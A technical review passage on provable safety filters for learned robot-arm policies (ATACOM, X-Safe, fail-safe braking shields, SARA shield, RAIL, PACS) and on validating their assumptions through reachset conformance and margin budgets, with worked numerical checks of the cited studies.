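Liu and colleagues used ATACOM to let a real KUKA arm learn air hockey by trial and error, under 21 constraints on its joints, hand, wrist and elbow. A policy that scored 87% of the time in simulation scored 12% of the time on the real table. After 3,000 practice shots over about 24 hours, it scored 71% of the time. The largest constraint violation in the evaluations was close to zero.

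The guarantee didn't fully hold in their simulations of the same task. Even when the formula used the arm's true top speed, the arm broke a constraint in 0.1% of episodes, mainly because the policy ran only 50 times a second and the arm didn't follow its commands exactly. Violations were more common when the formula overestimated the top speed, because the arm couldn't carry out some of the commands.

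Moving obstacles were harder to avoid. In one test, a simulated point robot had to get past ten obstacles that moved as fast as it did. It reached its target without a collision in 90% of episodes when it was given the obstacles' exact velocities, 64% when it estimated the velocities from noisy positions, and 34% when it treated the obstacles as stationary.

ATACOM can also be added to a policy that has already been trained. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) added it to the vision-language-action model π0 on a Franka Research 3. The policy chose actions 15 times a second and ATACOM adjusted them 60 times a second. In pick-and-place tasks, π0 alone often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. With ATACOM, every run was safe, the success rate was similar on average, and a successful run took 25 seconds instead of 23. Tölle and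 colleagues drew the boxes around the obstacles by hand, so the test doesn't show whether a perception system would have found them.

Their distance formula also contains an error. It measures from the point on each robot sphere that faces the *centre* of the obstacle's box, which isn't always the point nearest the box. For example, a sphere of radius 0.06 m overlaps a shelf 1 m long and 0.10 m thick by 1 cm when the sphere's centre is 0.45 m along from the middle of the shelf and 0.10 m above the shelf's centre line, but the formula gives a clearance of 3.7 cm. The error is much smaller for compact objects.

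For more complicated shapes, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) replaces the distance formula with a learned distance function. Verification then also requires a bound on that function's error.

### Shrinking actions into a sampled safe region

Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, don't need a distance formula. They need only a simulator that can tell whether a given configuration is in collision. For each action, X-Safe builds a region around the current configuration as follows:

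1. It starts with a box that contains every configuration the arm could reach in one step. On a simulated Franka Panda, each joint could move by at most 0.015 radians.
2. It samples 1,024 configurations in the box, plus a few around the start and end of the planned move, and checks them all for collisions.
3. If at most 1% collide, it accepts the region.
4. Otherwise, it searches the line from each colliding sample towards the planned move for the last collision-free point. It cuts off everything beyond that point with a flat plane, then samples again, for up to twelve rounds.

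The result is a *polytope*, a region with flat sides. The method adapts an algorithm from *Faster Algorithms for Growing Collision-Free Convex Polytopes in Robot Configuration Space* (Werner, Cohn and colleagues, 2024), which built much larger regions for motion planning. The original algorithm took about 0.8 seconds on an ordinary processor for one seven-joint arm near a shelf. *Superfast Configuration-Space Convex Set Computation on GPUs for Online Motion Planning* (Werner, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) moved the computation to graphics processors so that robots could plan in changing surroundings.

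X-Safe then shrinks the policy's action towards the current configuration, a step called *action masking*. If the box extends 0.015 radians in the direction of the action but the polytope extends only 0.009, X-Safe multiplies every action in that direction by 0.009/0.015 = 0.6. A move of 0.012 becomes 0.0072, and a move of 0.005 becomes 0.003 although it was already inside the polytope. This slows the arm near obstacles even when the policy's action is safe. If no polytope passes the test, the arm moves towards the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the last one.

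Beaudin and colleagues compared X-Safe with RAIL, a method based on reachable sets, in 200 simulated episodes. A Panda arm had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin.

| Controller | Tasks completed | Time steps in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy alone | 73.3% | 31.3% |
| With RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% |
| With X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% |

The paper's text gives the last figure as 0.02%. X-Safe changed the action in 54.2% of time steps, compared with 22.5% for RAIL, but most of its changes only slowed the arm. X-Safe's method for escaping from tight spots also helped. When the researchers replaced it with a simple stop, the arm got stuck near obstacles and completed only 44% of tasks.

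They also tested a camera-based policy on a real UFactory xArm7, with 25 runs per condition. Without an obstacle, the policy completed 64% of tasks. With a cylinder in its usual path, it completed 52% and hit something in every run. X-Safe prevented all collisions, but the policy completed only 44% of tasks, and successful runs took 97 seconds on average instead of 54. In some failed runs, the policy kept moving towards the obstacle and X-Safe kept moving the arm back. The researchers added a safety margin near the polytope's edge for these tests, so the results are for the basic method plus that margin. With no collisions in 25 runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence.

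### What X-Safe's guarantee covers

The theorem bounds the share of the polytope's volume that is in collision. With the paper's settings, this share should be at most 2%, with 99.5% confidence. Like the violation rate, this share isn't the probability of a collision, because the policy doesn't choose its actions uniformly.

The difference is large for an arm with seven joints. If the arm is at the centre of the box, its joints can turn in 2⁷ = 128 combinations of directions, each of which takes up 1/128 of the box, or 0.8%. Every move in one of these combinations could cause a collision, and the box would still meet the 2% requirement. About 8 of the 1,024 samples would collide, and the test accepts up to 10. If the policy chose moves from that combination, it could hit the obstacle every time. The extra samples around the planned move would probably reveal the problem, but the theorem doesn't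 depend on them.

Beaudin and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee assumes the policy picks its action uniformly at random from the polytope. They consider this reasonable because the policy takes only one action from each polytope, but a single action can still be drawn from a non-uniform distribution.

The sample count is also too low for the stated confidence. The theorem requires

M ≥ 2 ln(1/δ)/(ετ²)

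samples, where ε = 0.02 is the permitted share in collision, 1 − δ is the confidence, with δ = 0.005, and τ = 0.5 sets how strict the test is. This gives 2 × 5.30/(0.02 × 0.25), or about 2,119, but the paper lists 1,024. With base-10 logarithms the answer would be about 920, which might explain the choice, but the proof by Werner and colleagues uses natural logarithms.

With 1,024 samples, the same formula gives a confidence of 92.3% instead of 99.5%. The formula is conservative, so the real shortfall is smaller. An exact calculation shows that a region with 2% of its volume in collision would pass a single test 0.79% of the time, compared with the intended 0.5%. But X-Safe can repeat the test up to twelve times, and each repeat is another chance to pass by luck. The algorithm therefore requires higher confidence in each later round, which takes about 2,319 samples in the first round and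 4,307 in the twelfth. An engineer who wants the stated guarantee should use those sample counts and check that the arm can still react in time.

Even if all the assumptions held, a 2% chance of collision per action would be far too high for most uses. Over the average X-Safe episode of 1,057 steps, it would allow about 21 steps in collision, while the measured rate of 0.04% corresponds to about 0.4. X-Safe did much better in these tests than its theorem guarantees, but an engineer can't use the theorem to predict whether it would do so with another policy or in another scene.

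### Which limits suit this approach

Restricting actions works best for joint limits because the safe range of accelerations is exact, takes less than a millisecond to compute, and depends only on the joint's own state and published limits. An engineer can build this range into any policy that outputs joint accelerations.

Keeping the arm within fixed workspace walls also requires only the arm's dimensions, but avoiding collisions with objects requires a model of the scene. ATACOM needs the distance to each object, and X-Safe needs a copy of the scene in its simulator. If a glass is missing from that model, either method can let the arm knock it over. X-Safe's guarantee also holds only if objects stay still while the arm moves, so it doesn't extend to people.

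In tasks with sustained contact, such as grinding or inserting a peg, the permitted actions have to limit force or stiffness as well as position. Zhang and colleagues point out that safety in these tasks can't depend on position alone, because a position command that reaches into a stiff surface produces a large force. For example, if the arm's controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per metre, a target 1 cm below a rigid tabletop makes the arm press on it with 30 newtons, even with every joint well inside its range.

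## Safety filters that keep a verified stop available

X-Safe's guarantee requires objects to stay still while the arm moves, and a barrier filter needs a proof that some safe command always exists. Both conditions are hard to meet near people. Another kind of filter relies on braking. Before each short motion, it computes how the arm would stop afterwards, checks that this stop is safe, and stores the braking motion, called a *fail-safe trajectory*.

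### The check before each motion

The filter repeats these steps, often hundreds of times a second:

1. It takes the next short piece of the motion that the policy wants, for example the next 4 milliseconds.
2. It computes a braking motion from the end of that piece to a standstill.
3. It bounds the space that each link could occupy from now until standstill, allowing for tracking error. This is the arm's *reachable occupancy*.
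4. It bounds the space that each part of a person's body could occupy in the same period, using the last measured position and a maximum speed.
5. If the two can't overlap, the arm makes the short motion and the filter stores the new braking motion. If they might overlap, the arm carries out the braking motion stored earlier.

Suppose the robot's hand moves straight towards a person at 1.0 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it stops within 0.2 seconds and travels 0.10 m while braking. The filter checks every 0.05 seconds and assumes that people move at up to 2 m/s. Moving for 0.05 seconds and then stopping takes 0.25 seconds in total. In that time the hand travels 0.15 m and the person at most 0.50 m, so the check passes if they are more than 0.65 m apart.

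The check passes at a gap of 0.70 m. If the person then rushes at the arm at full speed, the gap is 0.55 m at the next check, which fails. The arm carries out the stored stop, during which its hand travels 0.10 m and the person travels 0.40 m, leaving a gap of 0.05 m when the arm comes to rest.

Frequent checks let the arm work closer to people. With a check every 0.2 seconds, the same hand would need a gap of 1.10 m, but with one every 4 milliseconds it needs only 0.51 m. The filter therefore usually runs much more often than the policy.

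The same check can cover joint limits. If the arm brakes along the path it was already following, and that path is within the joint limits, the arm stays within them while it stops.

### Why this works for any policy

The proof shows by induction that the arm always has a verified stop beginning at its current state.

If the arm starts at rest, it has a verified stop at the first step because it can stay where it is. Suppose it has a verified stop at some step. If the new check passes, the arm makes the short motion and arrives where the new, verified braking motion begins. If the check fails, the arm starts the stored braking motion, and the rest of that motion is still a verified stop. Either way, the arm has a verified stop at the next step, and therefore at every later step.

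The stored stop remains valid when the person moves, because the filter verified it against everything the person could do before the arm came to rest, including running straight at the arm.

By this argument, the arm would stop in time even if the policy chose its motions at random. The argument also holds if the computer is slow, as long as the filter treats an unfinished check as a failed one.

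The proof depends on the safe start, because if someone switches the filter on while the arm is already moving fast towards a person, there may be no safe stop to store. The proof also assumes that the arm can brake as planned, that the measured positions are accurate to within a known error, that nobody moves faster than the assumed speed, and that a stationary arm is safe.

An emergency stop gives a weaker guarantee if the filter hasn't checked in advance that the arm can stop safely. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) steers a robot hand controlled by a vision-language-action model around objects, and triggers an emergency stop when it finds no safe action. By then the arm may be moving too fast to stop in time.

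### A shield for reinforcement learning

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) applied this method to a simulated six-joint arm on a workbench. The policy chose a new target for the joints five times a second, and the shield checked the motion 250 times a second. Each check took about 0.5 milliseconds. The arm accelerated at up to 2 radians per second squared in ordinary motions, but could brake at 10 radians per second squared on the fail-safe trajectories.

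Capsules, which are quick to test for overlap, enclosed the arm's links and the person's body parts. The person's motion came from a recording of someone walking up to a bench and using a wrench, with random changes to the position and timing.

When the targets were random, an unshielded policy had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes, while the shielded policy had none. Both reached their target about 65% of the time. Most of the shielded policy's failures were timeouts, usually because the person blocked the way to the target.

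In a harder test, the person stood in the arm's shortest path. The shielded policy learned to get around the person, but the unshielded policy never did and still collided in about 25% of episodes late in training. Because a collision ended the episode, preventing collisions gave the shielded policy more chances to find a way around.

The guarantee covers people but may not cover fixed objects, such as a bench. For these, the software checked whether the arm would collide with anything at the target configuration and, if so, drew a new target at random. An arm can still hit a bench while moving between two collision-free configurations. The 2022 version also assumed that the arm followed its planned motion exactly, although Thumm and Althoff point to a method for including tracking error.

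### SARA shield: telling clamping from free contact

A filter that forbids all contact with people stops the arm often. SARA shield, the energy-based method of Thumm and colleagues, lets the arm keep moving if every possible contact would be low enough in energy. The permitted energy can be much higher when the person is free to move away, so the filter must first check whether the arm could clamp them.

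It assumes that clamping is possible unless it can rule it out. For clamping against a table or wall, any of these is enough:

- The person's body part can't reach the surface during the period checked.
- The gap between the link and the surface stays wider than the body part. If a link stays at least 0.15 m above a table, it can't clamp an arm that is 0.12 m thick.
- Every point on the link that could press towards the surface is moving away from it. Checking only the nearest point isn't enough, because a rotating link can move away at one end and close in at the other.

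Similar tests cover clamping between two links of the robot. The filter also has to consider several body parts at once, since a gap too wide to clamp one hand might clamp two. If body parts could touch each other, the filter treats them as one part with their combined thickness and the lowest of their energy limits.

In Thumm and colleagues' simulations with recordings of people at work, SARA shield let the arm cover 92.6% of its planned motion. The arm covered 82.3% when the filter treated every contact as clamping, and 59.2% when it had to stop before any contact. On a real arm with a sharp-edged tool, the figures were 93.7% with SARA shield and 55.9% with the method that stops the arm before any contact.

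Telling clamping apart from free contact gained about 10 percentage points for both blunt and sharp tools. The gain for blunt tools is puzzling, because their energy limits in the paper are the same for both kinds of contact, so the distinction should make no difference for a single body part. The rule for several body parts may explain the gain, since a hand near the face gets the face's much lower limit if the filter can't rule out clamping.

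The researchers also measured contacts with the real arm. In clamping tests with four tool shapes and five simulated body parts, no initial impact exceeded its force limit. To test free contact, they had the arm hit a pendulum and used the height of its swing to calculate the energy it gained, which was always below the limit set for the arm. The pendulum can gain less energy than the arm had, so this test shows that the energy transferred was acceptable, but not that the arm's own energy was within the limit.

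Engineers can also use the energy limits without the shield. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) compared a factory robot's recorded motions with SARA's limits. The highest energy in a blunt, free contact was 0.295 joules, below the 0.49 joules allowed for a hand. The analysis excluded the head and face. To meet the limits for those areas, the robot would have had to slow from 70% of its normal speed to about 43%. Because the analysis covered only recorded motions, it doesn't guarantee that a learned policy's future motions will stay within the limits.

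### Predicting people instead of assuming the worst

If a filter assumes that a person could move at full speed in any direction, the space the person might occupy grows quickly. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, replaced this assumption with a prediction from two camera images. They used conformal prediction to add a margin around each predicted body joint. The resulting regions were 7.6 times smaller in volume than the worst-case regions, so the arm could work closer to the person.

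The safety guarantee then becomes probabilistic. With 99.999% confidence, the rate of dangerous failures is at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour under conditions like those in the test data, where the person spent only 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If the risk is proportional to that time, someone there for 23 minutes an hour would face about ten times the rate. The method also assumes that exactly one person is present.

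Unfamiliar images could make the prediction badly wrong, so a monitor looks for them and substitutes earlier predictions. This reduced interruptions by 24% in real use. If the monitor misses an unfamiliar image, the person may be outside the predicted region, in which case the induction no longer guarantees their safety.

### RAIL: filtering policies trained on demonstrations

Policies that imitate human demonstrations usually output actions in chunks. *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) checks the part of each chunk that the arm would carry out before replanning, typically 8 or 16 actions, then searches for a stopping motion from the end of that part. If the check fails or the search finds no stopping motion, the arm carries out the one it has already stored.

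RAIL covers the motion between actions by bounding how far each joint could turn in every short interval and enclosing the space the links could sweep through. For example, a joint that starts at 1 radian per second and accelerates at no more than 10 radians per second squared turns at most 0.0625 radians in 0.05 seconds.

The acceleration bound may be too low. Jung and colleagues took it from the demonstrations and added a small margin, but a policy in an unfamiliar situation might accelerate harder. At 20 radians per second squared, the joint could move 0.075 radians, outside the computed range. An engineer can prevent this by making the motion controller enforce the assumed limit.

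On a real Franka arm, each plan took 0.42 seconds. The software computed it while the arm carried out the previous one, and assumed that all obstacles stayed still. That was reasonable for the wine glasses and stacked blocks in the test, but a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.67 m in 0.42 seconds.

In simulation, the arm had to pick up a can among clutter. The table shows how often two kinds of policy completed the task, and how often they did so without breaking a constraint.

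| Policy | Completed | Completed safely | Average time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 723 |
| Diffusion policy with RAIL | 68% | 68% | 1,385 |
| ACT, a transformer policy | 74% | 62% | 1,435 |
| ACT with RAIL | 58% | 58% | 1,294 |

Without the filter, the policies often succeeded by pushing the clutter aside. Jung and colleagues found that some of the highest-scoring policies relied on such violations and did much worse once the filter blocked them. A developer who compares policies by completion rate alone may therefore choose one that works poorly with a filter.

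RAIL helped some policies and hurt others. It raised the safe completion rate by 4 to 16 percentage points for diffusion policies that carried out 8 actions at a time. For ACT policies with 16 actions, the effect ranged from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 4. A loss means that the filter prevented more safe completions than it created. It can prevent one by rejecting a harmless motion because its bounds are too wide, or by forcing a stop from which the policy doesn't recover.

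Diffusion policies can sometimes avoid getting stuck because each attempt starts from new random numbers and may produce a different plan. In one run, the policy repeatedly generated unsafe plans for passing through a narrow gap before it generated a safe one. Such retries partly explain why episodes with the filtered diffusion policy took nearly twice as long.

RAIL had no collisions in these tests. In the later comparison by Beaudin and colleagues, which also used a can-picking task, RAIL was in collision for 0.8% of time steps, so the result may depend on the scene or the implementation.

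### PACS: braking along the policy's own path

A safety filter can put the arm in a situation not covered by the policy's training data. Römer and colleagues designed path-consistent safety filtering (PACS) to avoid this by changing how fast the arm moves along its path but not the path itself.

PACS turns a chunk of actions into a smooth path through all the requested configurations and computes the fastest motion along it that stays within the joints' speed, acceleration and jerk limits. This takes about 5 milliseconds. The filter then checks the motion and its fail-safe stop 1,000 times a second, and each check takes 0.20 milliseconds. When a person comes too close, the arm slows down or stops on the path, and it continues when the way is clear.

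Earlier filters of this type accepted only one target at a time, followed by a stop. When given a chunk of actions, the arm had to stop at every action or skip some. Planning through the whole chunk raised average success in simulation by 28 percentage points.

The policy also has to tolerate delays. Römer and colleagues gave their real-world policies camera images and joint angles but no joint speeds, so the policies received the same input at a given arm position whether the arm was moving slowly or fast.

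The simulations add a moving ball to three standard tasks: lifting a block, moving a can, and fitting a square nut over a peg. Each success rate comes from 100 runs.

| Method | Lift | Can | Square nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original controller | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS motion planning, braking off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
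| PACS, low-energy contact allowed | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Barrier filter | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

With the whole PACS system, average task success fell from the original controller's 0.91 to 0.72, even with low-energy contact allowed, and success on the square-nut task fell from 0.74 to 0.38. The braking made almost no difference to the average. Römer and colleagues' conclusion that PACS preserves task success to within 5 percentage points is therefore true only of the braking.

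Most of the loss occurred even with braking off. The policy's actions were changes in the hand's pose, which PACS had to convert into joint angles. Römer and colleagues think small errors in this conversion caused most of the drop on the precise square-nut task. The original controller also used eight 50-millisecond actions per plan instead of two 100-millisecond actions, so the conversion may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, adding PACS to such a policy brings the whole loss, not just the part due to braking.

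The results on a real Franka Research 3 support the claim better. In these experiments the policies output joint angles directly, so no conversion was needed. The tasks were sorting blocks beside a person, taking a block from someone's hand, and feeding. For feeding, the measured runs used a printed face with a hole for a mouth. The policies broke a safety limit in every run without the filter and in none with it. Average success was 0.79 without the filter and 0.80 with it.

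Each average comes from 120 runs, 30 for each of four combinations of policy and task, so the difference between the two averages is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The tests rule out a large drop like the barrier filter's in simulation, but they can't confirm a difference of less than 5 points.

### Stopping, steering or braking on the path

On the real sorting task, a barrier filter had a success rate of 0.43, compared with 0.80 for PACS. The barrier filter steered the arm away from the person and out of the region covered by the demonstrations. The policy often failed to recover, and when it did recover, it usually took a few seconds.

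Steering the arm off its path has a clear advantage over only slowing or stopping it when the policy still works after a detour. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested a conventional controller, which doesn't depend on training data. In 15,000 seconds of simulated work near a person, an arm that could only slow down or stop on its path completed 41 laps. With a barrier method that could also steer it, the arm completed 789 laps but reached only 92.91% of its waypoints.

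Path braking also fails if an obstacle stays on the path. The arm stops in front of it and stays there unless the policy generates another route. Römer and colleagues left such obstacles to future work.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied this situation on a real Panda arm, with an obstacle blocking the usual path in every run. They used a barrier filter to steer the hand around the obstacle. Without the filter, the vision-language-action model π0.5 put a sponge in a basket in 30% of runs and closed a drawer in 45%, but it hit the obstacle every time. With the filter, it hit nothing, but its success rate fell to 5% on each task. Another model, GR00T N1.5, succeeded in 40% of runs on each task with the filter.

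They then replaced the 150 extra demonstrations of the usual motion with 150 that took different routes, such as curving to the left or right. With the filter on, π0.5 now succeeded in 65% of runs on the first task and 75% on the second, even though the new demonstrations contained no obstacles. Demonstrations of going around an obstacle raised these figures to 75% and 90%. Even with the varied demonstrations, π0.5 without the filter avoided collisions in only 80% of runs on the sponge task, and in 50% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

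As in the earlier tests of AEGIS, steering can help a policy that has had no special training. In *VLPSA*'s simulated tests, π0.5 completed 49.1% of tasks without a filter, 55.5% with a barrier filter for the whole arm, and 68.1% with AEGIS, which protects only the hand. But on tasks that varied the target object, the whole-arm filter reduced success from 49.5% to 39.0%. Some runs failed because the policy kept moving to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

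The better method therefore depends mainly on how long the obstacle stays in the way. Braking works better when a person reaches across the arm's path for a moment, because it keeps the policy in situations like those it was trained on. A box standing on the path requires another route, and the policy needs training that covers it.

An engineer can combine a steering filter with one that keeps a verified stop available. The steering filter suggests a detour, and the second filter checks that the arm could stop at every point along it. The steering filter needs no safety proof of its own, because the second filter's proof by induction doesn't depend on where the proposed motion comes from. The combination also covers obstacles that move too fast to dodge, which *VLPSA* identifies as a limit of steering, provided that the assumed maximum obstacle speed is high enough.

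### When a stopped arm is still dangerous

The proof counts a stationary arm as safe, but people can still walk into it. In Thumm and Althoff's simulation, this happened in about 10% of the shielded episodes with random targets. They called these collisions safe, which is reasonable for a blunt arm but less so for one holding a knife or a hot pan. In the feeding task, the arm could stop with the fork in someone's mouth, and the person could get hurt if they turned their head.

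A stopped arm can also keep someone trapped. If it comes to rest on a person's hand, its motors or brakes hold it there, and the fail-safe trajectory contains no motion to release the hand. SARA shield limits the energy of the first impact but not the force that continues afterwards. To address that force, Thumm and colleagues added a separate reaction to contact, which responded within 100 milliseconds. It used a force sensor at the robot's hand, so it might not detect a person trapped under the forearm. Joint torque or motor current measurements can reveal contact elsewhere on the arm, but the software still has to choose a direction that frees the person without pressing on someone else.

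## Making the proof hold on the physical robot

The proofs for stored stops, reachable sets and barrier functions depend on assumptions about the arm and its surroundings. An engineer has to check these assumptions on the actual machine and needs a way to detect when one stops being true.

| Assumption | How to bound it | Evidence that it holds | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm model and payload | Record motions with an empty hand and with the heaviest load, cold and warm, and fit a disturbance set | New motions stay inside the predicted sets | A measured state outside the predicted set |
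| Tracking error | Record commanded and measured angles at full speed and load | The largest error in later runs stays below the bound | An error above the bound |
| Delay between sensing and motion | Time-stamp each measurement and the motion that follows it | Long recordings with the computer fully loaded | A late or missing message |
| Object positions from cameras | Compare estimates with positions measured by hand | Small errors in new scenes, with the objects and lighting of the real task | Two sensors disagree, or the arm touches something |
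| People's maximum speed | Take the value from a safety standard | Recordings of people at that workplace | A body part moves further between two measurements than the assumed speed allows |
| Number precision | Calculate the largest rounding error | An analysis of the exact code on the robot | The robot's output differs too much from a high-precision calculation |

If one of these signs appears, the arm should stop. But the stop may depend on the assumption that has just failed. For example, an arm carrying more weight than the model allows for may also take longer to brake. Triggering the stop early is therefore safer, for instance when the tracking error reaches 80% of its bound.

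### Fitting the disturbance set to recorded motions

*Conformance testing* is a way to choose W, the disturbance set in a reachable-set proof, from measurements. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has applied it to several robot arms. The engineer does the following:

1. Build a model that predicts one motion for each series of commands.
2. Record real motions together with their commands.
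3. Subtract the predicted positions from the measured ones.
4. Find the disturbance set that gives the smallest reachable sets still containing every measurement. For a linear model, this can be a linear program, which computers solve efficiently.
5. Repeat the safety proof with this set as W.

The joint whose next angle is 0.8q + 0.5 never passes 2.5 radians if the model is exact. If the recorded angles differ from the one-step predictions by between −0.004 and 0.006 radians, and that range is used as W, the errors add at most 0.006/0.2 = 0.03 radians to the angle. The joint then provably stays below 2.53 radians, far from its limit of 2.90.

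Liu and Althoff first did this for a real arm in 2018, in *Reachset Conformance of Forward Dynamic Models for the Formal Analysis of Robots*. They sent 152 series of motor torques to a six-joint Schunk arm, 15 times each from the same starting position, without correcting the motion along the way. The same torques produced visibly different motions, and joint temperature was one of the main reasons. For joint 1, the model needed an unexplained torque of between −2.7 and 3.6 N·m to cover the measured positions and speeds, but only −1.9 to 1.9 N·m to cover the positions alone. A proof that includes braking depends on speed, so it needs the wider range.

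A more accurate model leaves less of the robot's behaviour to be covered by uncertainty. In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) fitted six models to 33 minutes of data from the same type of arm. Modelling the communication delay and the software that estimates joint speed made the reachable sets for joint 1 about 15 times smaller.

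A model is *reachset conformant* if, at every moment, its reachable set contains every output the real robot can produce. Lützow and Althoff (2024) explain in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* that this is exactly the condition for transferring safety properties from the model to the robot. Reachset conformance isn't enough for rules that connect different moments. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) give the example of a pendulum that a disturbance moves left or right, where it stays for the next time step. The reachable sets for both steps contain both positions, so they allow a jump from left to right that the pendulum can't make. This doesn't affect a proof that the pendulum never hits a wall. But a rule such as "if it is on the left now, it is still there at the next step" requires *trace conformance*,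 which means that the model can reproduce each recorded motion as a whole. The paper's method, ConfID, can fit a model to either requirement.

### Why a fitted bound is not a proof

A disturbance set that covers every recorded motion may not cover the next one. Althoff (2023), in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*, notes that engineers can prove conformance only between two models, by showing that one model's reachable set contains the other's. They cannot compute the reachable set of a physical robot, so for a real arm they can only check the model against sampled motions.

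In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) had a three-joint robot hit a wooden board and fitted a model to ten recordings made at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s. The model also covered the measurements at three speeds in between, which they had not used for fitting. It did not cover the measurements at 0.25 m/s, because the stronger impact tilted the robot's mounting. Adding one recording at that speed fixed this but increased the allowance for error in the contact force from about ±154 to ±240 newtons. With a force limit of 300 newtons, an allowance that large makes safety much harder to prove.

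A large data set doesn't remove the problem. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff used each moment in their 33 minutes of data as the start of a new test case, which gave 497,880 cases per joint. All six models covered this data. But when the researchers used the models to tune the arm's motion controller, the ones that left out the communication delay led to settings that made the real arm unstable. One model that included the delay also needed correcting after a validation run with the new settings, which raised its fitted acceleration disturbance for joint 6 from 4.71 to 6.59 radians per second squared. Liu and colleagues therefore repeat the fitting, run the arm again and check the new data until the model covers it.

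An engineer can use statistics to estimate how likely a fitted bound is to fail. If they record 99 independent runs and use the largest error as the bound, the chance that the next run exceeds it is at most 1 in 100, as long as the conditions stay the same. The 497,880 test cases don't justify a figure of 1 in 497,881 because they aren't independent. Each begins only 4 milliseconds after the previous one, so consecutive cases contain mostly the same motion. ConfID has a similar guarantee for unseen motions. It holds however the errors are distributed, but only if the new motions come from the same source as the recorded ones.

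Some published error bounds don't cover all the recorded data. *Robust Convex Model Predictive Control with collision avoidance guarantees for robot manipulators* (2025) estimates the model error of a Franka arm from public recordings and uses a bound that covers about 95% of the data. At 100 measurements a second, about five exceed the bound every second on average. A proof based on that bound doesn't apply to any motion in which a larger error occurs.

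Sensor errors complicate the check. Suppose the model predicts that a joint stays below 2.530 radians, and its sensor is accurate to within 0.001 radians. A reading of 2.5305 is inconclusive, because the true angle could be on either side of the prediction. A reading of 2.532 contradicts the model, because the true angle is at least 2.531. W can also come out too small if the engineer fits it with a tool that computes loose reachable sets, because the extra room in those sets can cover part of the real disturbance. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the final proof to use the same algorithm or a looser one.

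A new gripper or a heavier part can invalidate the fitted set. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) recommends enlarging the set immediately after such a change and then refitting it to new measurements. The paper also proves that conformant models of separate parts combine into a conformant model of the whole. For three parts with four versions each, an engineer can test 12 versions instead of 64 combinations. The experiments used a car's brake system, so an engineer would still have to show that the method gives usefully small sets for an arm.

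### Adding up the margins

Suppose, as an illustration, that a robot's hand must stay at least 50 mm from a wall. A proof about commanded positions has to keep the hand's commanded position more than 50 mm away.

| Item | Distance |
|---|---|
| Required distance | 50 mm |
| Tracking error | 3 mm |
| Calibration error in the wall's position relative to the robot | 4 mm |
| Delay × speed: 0.02 s × 0.5 m/s | 10 mm |
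| **Distance to prove for the commanded hand** | **67 mm** |

The hand's tracking error comes from errors in the joint angles. If each joint of the flat arm with links of 0.4 m and 0.3 m can be off by 0.003 radians, the error at the first joint shifts the outstretched hand by up to 0.003 × 0.7 m = 2.1 mm and the error at the second by up to 0.003 × 0.3 m = 0.9 mm, for a total of up to 3 mm. Braking distance adds to this total if the proof doesn't already include it.

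At 1 m/s, the allowance for delay doubles and the total becomes 77 mm. If the delay occasionally reaches 0.05 seconds instead of 0.02, the total rises to 107 mm. The allowance should therefore be based on the maximum delay rather than the average, and the software should treat any message later than the assumed maximum as a fault. The Schunk arm's central computer ran on a 4-millisecond cycle, and Liu, Schürmann and Althoff assumed a delay of one cycle for the measurement and another for the command. At 1 m/s, those 8 milliseconds amount to 8 mm of travel.

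A proof needs the plain sum of the three errors, 17 mm here, because all three can reach their maximum at once. Engineers often combine independent errors by adding their squares and taking the square root, which is reasonable for a typical error and would give a margin of about 11 mm. A tracking error measured while the arm is moving already includes the lag between command and motion, so the delay term then needs to cover only the remaining delays. Otherwise the lag is counted twice.

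People need a larger margin because they move. Thumm and colleagues measure body position with a motion-capture system and assume known bounds on its error and delay. With an error of 20 mm and a delay of 0.05 seconds, someone moving at 1.6 m/s could be 100 mm from the measured position before the robot starts to react. A person's arm can swing faster than 1.6 m/s, and then the proof no longer applies. The check for clamping uses body-part sizes that 95% of people don't exceed, and it relies on someone telling the system when a larger person is nearby.

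The most extreme movements a person could make are hard to record. *Reachset conformance testing of human arms with a biomechanical model* (Stark, Pereira and Althoff, 2018) instead uses a detailed computer model of the human body to search for them, and tests whether a simple prediction of the space an arm could occupy still contains them. This test can show that the predicted space is too small, but it can't prove that the space is large enough for every real person.

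### Rounding errors

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) shows how rounding can break a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. In its example, a robot at distance p from a wall chooses a new forward speed v at least every T seconds and can't reverse. In exact arithmetic, the rule p − Tv ≥ 0 keeps it safe forever. But when the robot is right at the wall, the only permitted speed is zero, and a rounding error that makes the speed even slightly positive causes a collision. Similar errors can push the robot forward a little at every decision, so stopping earlier doesn't help, and the robot has to be able to back away.

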